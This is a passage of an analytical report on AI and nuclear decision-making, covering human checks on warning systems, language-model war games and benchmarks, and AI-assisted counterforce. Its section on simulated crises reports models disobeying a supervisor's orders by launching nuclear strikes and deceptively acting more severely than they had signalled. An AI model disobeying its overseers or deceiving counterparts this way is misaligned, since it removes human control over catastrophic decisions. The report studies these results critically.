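Changes in doctrine, such as a plan to wait out an attack, could also give leaders more time to decide, but the United States had no official method for comparing them with AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

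### Is a human check enough?

After the 1980 alarms Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured President Carter that there was no chance that anyone would take an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer data, according to Time. Hart and Goldwater also concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognised the machines' mistakes. But that record covers only four second-stage alarms, and a human check that failed 40 per cent of the time would still have a 13 per cent chance of getting all four right. None of the four happened during a war, when an attack would have seemed much more likely.

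The check worked for three reasons, which are more informative than the number of successes. Officers at Strategic Air Command could compare NORAD's report with data they received directly from the satellites and radars. They also dealt with false alarms so often that an error was a natural explanation. Their first response, starting the bombers' engines, was easy to reverse.

AI could remove the first two advantages. If one program combines all the sensor data into a single picture, officers may have nothing to compare it with. If it also filters out most of the small false alarms, they will get less practice at recognising one. Teams that use AI may also be smaller. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 soldiers using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. The smaller team needs far less labour, but it has far fewer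 people to notice a mistake.

Adding human checks helps only if the people checking have different information. In the aircraft experiment, the public followed wrong advice about 18 per cent of the time. If three officers were each that likely to accept a false alarm, and judged it independently, all three would accept it in about 0.6 per cent of cases. If they all relied on the same misleading summary, the figure could be close to 18 per cent. Shanahan's concern about hidden AI applies here, because officers who did not know two reports came from the same model might treat them as separate evidence.

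On 28 February 2026, during a conventional war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The American military was using AI to identify targets in that war, but this alone does not establish that AI selected the school as a target.

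A human check is therefore not enough by itself, but it can be a good safeguard if officers can challenge the AI's output. They need at least one source of data that the AI has not processed, and they could record their own judgement before seeing that output. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

After the June 1980 false alarms, NORAD let officers see for the first time what its computers were sending to the other command posts. Hart and Goldwater also wanted the people who judged whether an attack was under way to be separate from those who managed the response. AI decision support could undermine this separation by showing the warning and the nuclear options on the same screen, because a list of possible retaliatory strikes suggests that the attack is real.

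## How language models choose in simulated nuclear crises

If a language model drew up a list of possible retaliatory strikes, its tendencies would affect which options officers saw. Since 2024 researchers have studied these tendencies by giving language models invented crises and recording their choices. The researchers are concerned about models that assess a crisis or draft options for people, which is the kind of work the Pentagon wants commercial models to do. They do not propose that a model should ever order a launch.

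Two experiments seem to contradict each other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models lead rival states and reported nuclear use in nearly every game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice in separate scenarios, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers.

### Early experiments

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented nations, which could sign trade agreements, exchange messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation. But according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated significantly at the start, and in rare cases most of them took a violent or nuclear action. The same paper describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, including o1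 and Claude 3.5, in which models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not make them safer.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had language models and national security experts each play a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options, but it compared models with people, which neither of the 2026 experiments did. Payne summarizes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Jensen and colleagues say only that models "can be" more aggressive. They also cite Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), who found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, could change a model's decision.

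### Payne's war games

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads, better technology and a cautious young president. State Beta had 347 warheads, a much larger army and an unpredictable premier with a high tolerance for risk.

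Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action (the signal) and then chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could react to the other's move until the next turn. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each action by severity, with a limited nuclear strike on a military target at 450 and all-out strategic nuclear war at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

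The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and the wider the gap in severity, the more it gained. A large enough lead won the game at once. The game also included random accidents: whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, which could be as little as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that action with one up to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

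The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels. Each model took a side 14 times, counting its game against itself twice.

| Model | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both through accidents |

Payne describes everything at 450 or higher as tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller nuclear weapons on the battlefield. But levels 850 and 950 are threats of a strategic attack, and he seems to count them as use. The figures also include actions that an accident made more severe. Deliberate nuclear use was therefore probably somewhat rarer than in the table, though still common. Payne has put his full results online, so other researchers could work out the exact number.

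Several press reports gave a single figure, nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. Payne uses this figure twice, first for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and later for games with tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* repeats the later figure, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports it as at least one nuclear detonation in 20 of the 21 matches. The 95 per cent is consistent with the table because a game counts if either side reached 450. The one game that did not count was apparently GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. However, "detonation" is an overstatement if some of the other 20 games reached 450 only through a threat.

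Tom's Hardware also wrote that the models launched three strategic strikes, but only Gemini chose to launch one. GPT-5.2 chose level 725, a series of tactical strikes, in one game and level 950, a final warning, in another, and accidents raised both to 1,000. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, complains that one of Payne's charts presents such accidents as the model's own behaviour. The complaint is fair, although Payne does explain the accidents in the text. Accidents could only make a move more severe, and 46 occurred across 18 of the 21 games.

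No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the prompts suggested considering it. The opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression.

### Why the models kept escalating

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model took any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

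The scoring is a simpler explanation, because a side that conceded while its opponent advanced would lose territory, and territory decided the game. Nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose level 1,000 on the same turn. A side that chose it alone could win, and the published rules did not count civilian deaths. GPT-5.2 seems to have understood the incentive, since it wrote in one game that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)".

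Payne's results cannot show that the models were more likely to use nuclear weapons than people would have been, because he had no people play the same game. He calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders have never faced a crisis with these rules, so human players would be a fairer comparison.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. It reached 450 or higher all eight times it played a side with a deadline, but only one of the six times it played without one. Against the other two models, it won six of eight games with a deadline and lost all four without one. Payne suspects that the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. He thinks this training discouraged escalation without ruling it out, so GPT-5.2 could still escalate when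 it faced certain defeat. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, intelligence reports indicated that the opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear strike, and according to the prompt, success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the government faced violent overthrow and "all options must be considered". All three cases of strategic nuclear war came from these two scenarios. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. A model that follows instructions might have become more aggressive because the prompt's wording nearly amounted to an instruction to do so.

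Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported this as the response to nuclear use, but the figure also covers nuclear signals. For moves at 450 or higher, Payne gives the rate as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. Since backing down meant losing territory, the scoring may explain this result too.

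The evidence that the models deceived each other is harder to judge. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range, which includes limited nuclear use, they were more severe than announced 70 per cent of the time. Payne regards this as a cunning strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. But his appendices are inconsistent about when the opponent saw a signal. One describes signals as communication within a turn, and another says the opponent saw them only on the next turn. If the second is correct, a false signal could not mislead the opponent about the move it accompanied, though it could still affect the model's reputation.

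His main example from GPT-5.2 is also weaker than it looks. On the turn when the model supposedly exploited its reputation for restraint, it both signalled and chose 725, and the accident then raised that to 1,000.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI, tested eight language models on 151 scenarios written by two of the team. Seventy-six scenarios are about escalation in a crisis or war, and there are 25 each on arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team put different countries into each scenario and varied some of the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers in total.

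The prompt cast the model as an adviser on nuclear decisions and required it to recommend one of the options. In one escalation scenario, conventional Chinese strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. The model can recommend no further escalation, the threat or use of more conventional force, a threat to use nuclear weapons, or a nuclear first strike. In the published example, Gemini recommended the nuclear threat, on the grounds that a first strike would be disproportionate.

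The table shows the models' answers to the escalation scenarios. The last column shows the share of prompts for which a model gave the same answer all five times.

| Model | No escalation | Conventional threat or use | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Five identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.5% | 44.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.9% | 41.8% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
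| ERNIE 4.5 | 55.4% | 36.3% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.8% | 29.0% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.4% | 44.7% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.4% | 48.5% | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.0% | 50.3% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 45.2% | 39.3% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers, and almost all of these were threats. There is no clear national pattern, because the two models that chose nuclear options most often, GLM and DeepSeek, are Chinese, but so is ERNIE, which chose them least. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but it also recommended no escalation most often. There are no human answers to the same questions, so it is impossible to say whether experienced officers would recommend a nuclear threat in more or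 less than 15 per cent of answers.

Overall, a model's five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. This is less erratic than it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would give it five times running in about 44 per cent of cases. The researchers also shuffled the options each time and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the output. More worryingly, for 24 per cent of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. For 11 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option on one run and no escalation at all on another.

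The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. Across the eight models, 31 per cent of answers for North Korea chose nuclear options, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan, 17 for Russia, 12 for China and 10 for the United States. GLM chose them 55 per cent of the time for North Korea and 13 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different doctrines. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge of no first use. But doctrine cannot easily explain why France's rate was almost the same as Russia's and higher than Britain's.

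Adding alarming sentences had less effect. The researchers told the models that the situation threatened the state's survival, and that either some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike or such a strike was an option. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no clear change for the other five models. When the added text mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers clearly changed, by 5.4 points. The researchers never tested the sentence about survival by itself, so its effect can't be separated from that of mentioning a strike.

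All these prompts were in English. Touchent, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), tested nine models in a game, varying only the language. In the game, one of two invented countries had nuclear weapons and could win by using them. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. American and Chinese staff would presumably question their models in different languages, so they might get different advice even from the same model.

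A model's answers about escalation were also a poor guide to its answers about arms control. Claude was one of the less forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control in 54 per cent of answers. GLM declined in 72 per cent. However, the models could only accept or refuse an agreement. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option in a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. The refusals are therefore weak evidence that a model opposes arms control.

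### Why the two studies differ so much

Much of the contrast comes from counting games in one study and answers in the other. Payne lists 28 choices at 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. The last turns of the 21 games could add at most 42 more, so between 4 and 11 per cent of the models' roughly 650 choices were at that level. An average game had about 31 choices, and a 7 per cent chance on each would produce at least one choice at that level in about 90 per cent of games.

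The results still differ greatly for GPT-5.2, the only model in both studies. At least 2.5 per cent of its choices in the war games were at 450 or higher, while in the benchmark it recommended actually using nuclear weapons in under 0.01 per cent of its escalation answers. Some of those choices may have been threats, but GPT-5.2 did use nuclear weapons in some games.

One likely reason is that the war games had a live opponent. Each side's escalation gave the other a reason to escalate further, whereas a benchmark question ends with the model's answer. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the alliance scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. When GPT-5.2 faced Claude in the same scenario, the game reached a nuclear attack on a homeland military base. This compares one game of each kind, and Payne says that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding.

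Alarming language alone doesn't seem to make GPT-5.2 escalate sharply. The benchmark's sentences about national survival raised the model's nuclear recommendations by only about 4 points. Deadlines probably explain more of its behaviour, and the benchmark had no final turn on which the side with less territory lost everything.

The war games also offered more options for nuclear use than the benchmark. They included several kinds of limited strike between a threat and all-out war, and GPT-5.2 chose tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The benchmark had only one option for nuclear use, which was a first strike in the example about China. A model that would accept a small strike but not a large one might look aggressive in the war games and restrained in the benchmark.

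Finally, the war games cast the model as a leader with a biography and a reputation to protect, whereas the benchmark made it an adviser. A model playing an unpredictable premier may make unpredictable decisions because the role calls for them. The size of this effect is still unknown, because neither study gave the same model the same crisis in both roles. A useful next experiment would do that with GPT-5.2, then add the deadline and the opponent one at a time.

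A headquarters would most likely use a model as an adviser, so the benchmark is the better guide to its role. But staff would consult it repeatedly as time ran out in a crisis, which is closer to the war games. Neither study tested the newest models or a system in military service, with its own instructions, documents and software. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately and studying whether a model's recommendations change people's decisions. The risk of automation bias would be greatest for an officer who asked only once, because a single answer would not show that the model might recommend something else if asked again.

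## Whether AI can find and destroy nuclear forces

Leaders would be more tempted to follow advice to launch a nuclear first strike if the strike could destroy every weapon the enemy might fire back. In a war with China, such a disarming strike would have to hit silos, mobile launchers and submarines almost at once, because the first explosion would warn the remaining crews. The attacker would have to detect, identify and track each weapon, strike before it moved or fired, and destroy it. Missile defences would then have to intercept any missiles that survived. AI could help most with detection, identification and tracking, which depend on interpreting data. The later steps depend more on distance, speed and explosive force.

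### How good a strike would have to be

Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and an attacker has the same chance, *p*, of destroying each one, whatever happens to the others. On average, 100(1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
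| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.95% | 0.05 | 95% |

A government that wanted to be 95 per cent sure of destroying all 100 launchers would therefore have to keep its chance of missing each one to about 1 in 2,000. It would have to detect, identify, track, strike in time and destroy every launcher. If each of these five steps works 98 per cent of the time, all five work together about 90 per cent of the time, and about ten launchers survive. Software that made the first three steps perfect would still leave about four. To reach 99.95 per cent overall, each step could fail only about once in 10,000 attempts.

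Planners would also have to know that their system was this good. They would need about 6,000 realistic trials without a miss to be 95 per cent confident of a 99.95 per cent success rate, but nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's real nuclear forces.

### Silos

Missiles in silos are the easiest nuclear weapons to find because silos never move. During the Cold War, concrete and steel protected silos because most attacking missiles could not land close enough to break them open. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

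Better guidance, rather than AI, accounts for most of this change. A warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its explosive yield, so a warhead that lands twice as close to its target needs only one-eighth of the yield to destroy it. Press's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* compares the 1985 and current versions of the land-based Minuteman III missile in attacks that use two warheads against a Russian silo. The 1985 version had a 79 per cent chance of destroying the silo. The current version, whose typical miss distance has fallen from 183 metres to about 120, would have a 96 per cent chance.

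If the 96 per cent also applied to China's 320 new silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, two warheads per silo would leave about 13 silos intact. Three per silo would leave two or three, with an 8 per cent chance of leaving none. Planners used to avoid sending three because one warhead's explosion could destroy the next, but Press thinks better accuracy has greatly reduced that problem. Sending three per silo would use 960 warheads, more than half of those the United States has deployed, and leave fewer to deter Russia.

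AI could save some of these warheads by working out which silos hold armed missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that China has produced about half of the warheads it will eventually assign to its new solid-fuelled silo missiles. But if the software wrongly marked a silo as empty, an attacker who skipped it would leave a working missile. Software also cannot shorten the half-hour flight of a missile from the United States. If Chinese sensors detected the attack, crews could fire their missiles before the American warheads hit the silos.

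### Mobile launchers

A mobile launcher has little armour, so its safety depends on the enemy not knowing where it is. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled greatly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. The Belfer Center brief argues that the United States now has much better tools, including radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. Radar works at night and through cloud. AI can search far more images than human analysts could, looking for the outline of a launcher or patterns such as a convoy leaving its base.

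Identifying the right launcher is harder. It may be hidden in a tunnel or under a net, and an object in the open may be a decoy. Even a real launcher may carry a conventional missile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists assumes that only about a third of the launchers for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, have a nuclear mission. A satellite image does not show whether the warhead inside is nuclear, so AI would have to infer this from other evidence, such as the unit's guards or its visits to a warhead depot.

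The attacker must also know where the launcher will be when the weapon arrives. The Federation of American Scientists' *Geolocating China's Unprecedented Missile Launch* narrowed down where on Hainan island China had fired a mobile missile, partly from the position of a launcher on a road 1.9 kilometres away, but only after the launch.

Suppose a launcher drives off at 40 kilometres an hour just after a satellite spots it. An intercontinental missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and by then the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys vehicles within 3 kilometres, covering that area would take at least 45 warheads. If the weapon arrived in ten minutes, about five would be enough. Roads and hills would narrow the search, and AI could predict likely routes, but a faster weapon, or one launched from closer, would help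 more.

Tracking the launcher while the weapon is in flight would also help, but only if the attacker could redirect the weapon. Press writes that American nuclear weapons generally do not depend on outside signals for guidance, because the signals could fail in a nuclear war or give an enemy a way to interfere. Aircraft and many conventional missiles can receive new coordinates in flight, but they would first have to get much closer to China and through its air defences.

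How exposed China's launchers are also depends on when the attack comes. A surprise attack in peacetime could concentrate on the depots that hold most of the warheads. In a crisis, the force would be much harder to destroy once it had dispersed, but easier to spot while it was moving.

### Submarines

Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves over short distances, so the cameras and radars that find vehicles on land cannot detect a submarine at depth. Navies search for submarines mainly by listening. AI can help separate the faint sound of a propeller from the noise of waves, whales and merchant ships, and combine recordings from many underwater microphones, but it cannot recover a sound that reached none of them.

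Keeping track of a submarine is as hard as finding it. If a patrol loses contact with a submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 250 square kilometres after an hour. After a day, the area would be almost 150,000 square kilometres, larger than Greece.

Even without modern AI, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War, according to the Belfer Center brief. China's six missile submarines are noisy, and only some are at sea at any time. If two were on patrol and an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of sinking each, it would have an 81 per cent chance of sinking both. But a single surviving submarine would still carry 12 missiles. The attacker's own submarines or underwater drones would also have to wait unnoticed in waters that China defends, perhaps for weeks, until the rest of the attack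 was ready.

American submarines are much safer. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, an exchange with Lieber and Press, objected that the two had given no technically valid basis for thinking that these submarines were becoming vulnerable. Their objection seems right for now. Press's later paper points to underwater drones and early-stage quantum sensors, and reports that even sceptics expected fairly mature versions in about a decade. China is also working on detecting submarines, according to a 2025 article on its undersea sensor network in Singer's collection *China's Technology and Military*. If such a network ever worked across whole oceans, the United States would lose more than China, because it relies more on submarines.

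### Stopping missiles before and after launch

A strike that destroyed 90 per cent of launchers, followed by a defence that stopped 90 per cent of the remaining missiles, would be as effective as a strike that destroyed 99 per cent of launchers with no defence. Chinese leaders might therefore fear even a defence that could not stop a full Chinese attack, because it would only have to stop the missiles that survived an American first strike.

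Press describes new American naval radars that are 35 times as sensitive as older ones. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the new radars can detect the same target about 2.4 times as far away. A few ships could then help protect a very large area, and might have time to fire at a missile, check the result and fire again. Press still does not expect an impenetrable defence. Space has no air to slow a light decoy, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. AI can distinguish them only if a sensor detects some difference, such as in how they move or cool.

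Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025, is meant to protect the whole United States, partly with interceptors in orbit. These would try to hit missiles during the few minutes when their engines are burning, before they can release decoys. AI could speed up the choice of which interceptor to fire. But interceptors in low orbit constantly circle the earth, so most would be too far away at any moment. If, for illustration, one in 500 were close enough, stopping 20 missiles fired together would take 10,000 interceptors, even if none missed. Whatever the real fraction, an attacker could raise the number needed by launching more missiles at once from the same area.

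Left-of-launch operations would disable missiles before they take off, for example by hacking their software, jamming the crews' orders, sabotaging parts or bombing a launcher as it prepares to fire. AI could search the software for weaknesses or recognise when a launcher is preparing to fire. Press quotes an American nuclear expert who wished enemies would let their weapons receive guidance updates in flight, because "we'd be in there in a minute".

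Careful states keep their missile systems isolated, so an attacker might need a spy or a tampered component to get in. An ordinary software update could later remove the weakness the attack relies on without the attacker noticing, and testing the attack on the real missiles would risk revealing it. The United States could not count on such an operation as it can on a known number of warheads.

### When failures are linked

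Cyberattacks also break the assumption that launchers survive or fail independently. A flaw in software that all the launchers use could disable them all. The next table compares launchers that survive or fail independently, in groups of ten, and as a single force.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | None of 100 survives: independent | Groups of ten | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 35% | 90% |
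| 99% | 37% | 90% | 99% |

The average number of survivors is the same across each row. Linking the launchers' fates makes a perfect strike more likely, but it also means that a failed strike leaves more survivors. In the last column, a failed strike leaves all 100 launchers. Their fates might be linked because they use the same radio system, or because AI has learned a habit that all their crews share. A single decoy design could protect the whole force if it reliably fooled the attacker's program.

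The attacker would not know in advance which of these cases was real. Suppose American planners see an 80 per cent chance that their system has a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and a 20 per cent chance that a secret Chinese countermeasure cuts this to 90 per cent. The chance that no launcher survives is then 76 per cent, and there is a one in five chance that about ten do. A president who accepted those odds would risk the destruction of several American cities.

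### Is it getting harder to hide?

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable. States have protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press argue that greater accuracy has made hardening less effective, better sensors are making hiding less effective, and reductions since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to target. They recommend that the United States improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and avoid cutting its own arsenal.

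Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, disagrees. In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that AI can help the side hiding its forces as well as the side searching for them. In a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also doubted that AI would soon end mutual deterrence, since states can respond with decoys, better hiding and other countermeasures. Press acknowledges the debate about deception but replies that AI is good at finding faint patterns in noise and will improve as it trains on more data about submarines and launchers.

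Decoys illustrate the difficulty of that task. Suppose there are 900 decoys among 100 real launchers, and an AI program rejects 90 per cent of the decoys but also 1 per cent of the real launchers. The attacker's list shrinks from 1,000 targets to 189, but it omits one real launcher. If the programmers raised the threshold for rejecting a target, the program would reject fewer real launchers but also fewer decoys, so the attacker would need more weapons.

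Lieber and Press have the better argument about silos, though mainly because of missile accuracy rather than AI. Their critics seem closer to the truth about mobile launchers and submarines, because an attacker has to find nearly all of them. Lieber and Press wrote in 2017 that finding mobile forces was still a major challenge, and they based their case partly on where the technology was heading. AI has improved a great deal since then, which helps their case, but better image recognition does not shorten missile flight times or make it easier to see through seawater.

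### What Chinese researchers fear

On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, also interviewed experts and former American officials. The Chinese researchers warned that AI could help American forces to detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. udn's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* reports that Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that China worries about any weapon being attacked as soon as it leaves its hiding place or starts to move. Dispersing weapons in a crisis would expose them in this way.

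Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the newspaper that China has to judge whether, in an extreme case, the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. Researchers also study how the American military uses AI to choose targets in conventional wars, and Chinese missile forces closely follow US Strategic Command's plans. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the American lead in advanced chips adds to China's worry.

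The review cites two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who wrote that AI and other technologies could cut American nuclear decision-making from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. udn describes this as a hypothetical scenario. The estimate covers only the time needed to decide, which is part of the time needed to strike.

Cutting the time taken to decide on a strike from 30 minutes to 90 seconds would reduce the time between spotting a mobile launcher and hitting it with an intercontinental missile from 60 minutes to about 32. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could still travel 21 kilometres in that time. A president planning a first strike on silos could take days to decide without losing the targets. A faster decision would therefore matter most if the United States already had fast weapons close to China and a reliable way to track launchers.

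Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that their own side's use of AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic. China's Rocket Force is studying how AI could help its ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past defences. A Reuters review of patents, tenders and research papers, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found that China's armed forces were also developing ways to analyse satellite and drone images quickly.

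*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a SIPRI study, describes a 2018 Tsinghua report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng. They argued that AI could upset the balance between major powers without being able to destroy every missile, because it would only have to make retaliation less credible. They wrote that American technology for tracking mobile launchers was already worrying China and Russia. They expected leaders who felt exposed to face more pressure to strike first, and feared that an arms race could lead states to deploy unsafe AI.

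Chen and Zhu also suggested countermeasures, including attacking the enemy's sensors, strategic deception and using AI to produce false signals. China seems interested in attacking sensors. Chinese experts see "a number of vulnerabilities" in the American undersea surveillance system, according to a US naval academic in Military Times. The 2018 report warned that such countermeasures could themselves cause misjudgement and accidental escalation. But it also said that stronger silos could preserve a second strike, and that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other.

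None of this establishes that American AI can find China's missiles. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) points out that the newspaper's review reports fears and forecasts but doesn't demonstrate this capability or include an official statement from Beijing. Saalman adds that Chinese academic studies draw on Western writing, especially American, so some of the Chinese fear may come from arguments by writers like Lieber and Press rather than from independent evidence.

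Chinese studies are also easy to over-interpret. An earlier New York Times report drew on dozens of Chinese military studies to suggest a possible major shift in China's nuclear doctrine. *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reviews the Chinese sources and finds little evidence of such a shift. The 2026 review's claim is more modest because it concerns only what researchers worry about, and Saalman's separate survey supports it. It is less certain that Xi and his generals share the worry, though Sun says the risks weigh heavily in Beijing's strategic thinking.

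### What fear alone can do

A government may react even if it only suspects that its weapons are vulnerable. Suppose Chinese planners want ten launchers to survive an attack. If they think the United States can destroy 90 per cent, they need 100 launchers. At 95 per cent they need 200, and at 99 per cent they need 1,000. Because they cannot inspect American software, cautious planners would assume a high percentage and want more launchers, which would worsen the security dilemma.

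Deterrence theorists disagree about how many surviving weapons are enough. Press calls some of them optimists, because they think even a small chance of retaliation would stop most attackers. The pessimists want retaliation to be assured, even against a desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Press says nearly all nuclear-armed states have followed the pessimists in building their forces, including China, which was the exception for years. He also says that even people who doubt AI's ability to find weapons accept that it will make the commanders of nuclear forces less confident.

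Fear of AI could also make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's report on the review. Lieber and Press pointed out in 2017 that a treaty cutting only nuclear weapons would leave an attacker fewer targets to destroy, while conventional missiles, sensors and defences kept improving. A future agreement might have to cover some of these too, although Lieber and Press thought an arms race was nearly inevitable because armies want the same sensors and precise weapons for conventional war.

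If Zhao (2024) is right, even a convincing demonstration that American AI could not find China's launchers might not end China's nuclear build-up. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao writes that many Chinese nuclear experts think mutual vulnerability reduces the risk of war, but that political leaders have a different idea of stability, in which the United States accepts the legitimacy of China's political system and respects what Beijing calls its core interests.

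Launch on warning is a cheaper alternative to a larger arsenal. If a country can launch its missiles before an attack lands, 100 launchers may be enough, however accurate the attacker is. According to Saalman, China's November 2025 white paper on arms control listed early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities China was building. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon reported China had fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024. Such drills would be useful for launch on warning, but also for retaliation after an attack.

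Launch on warning makes a false alarm more dangerous. A Chinese leader who believed that American AI could find nearly all of China's launchers would have less reason to wait for a second sensor to confirm an attack. The belief could have that effect even if the American system did not work.

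## How conventional and cyber operations could turn nuclear

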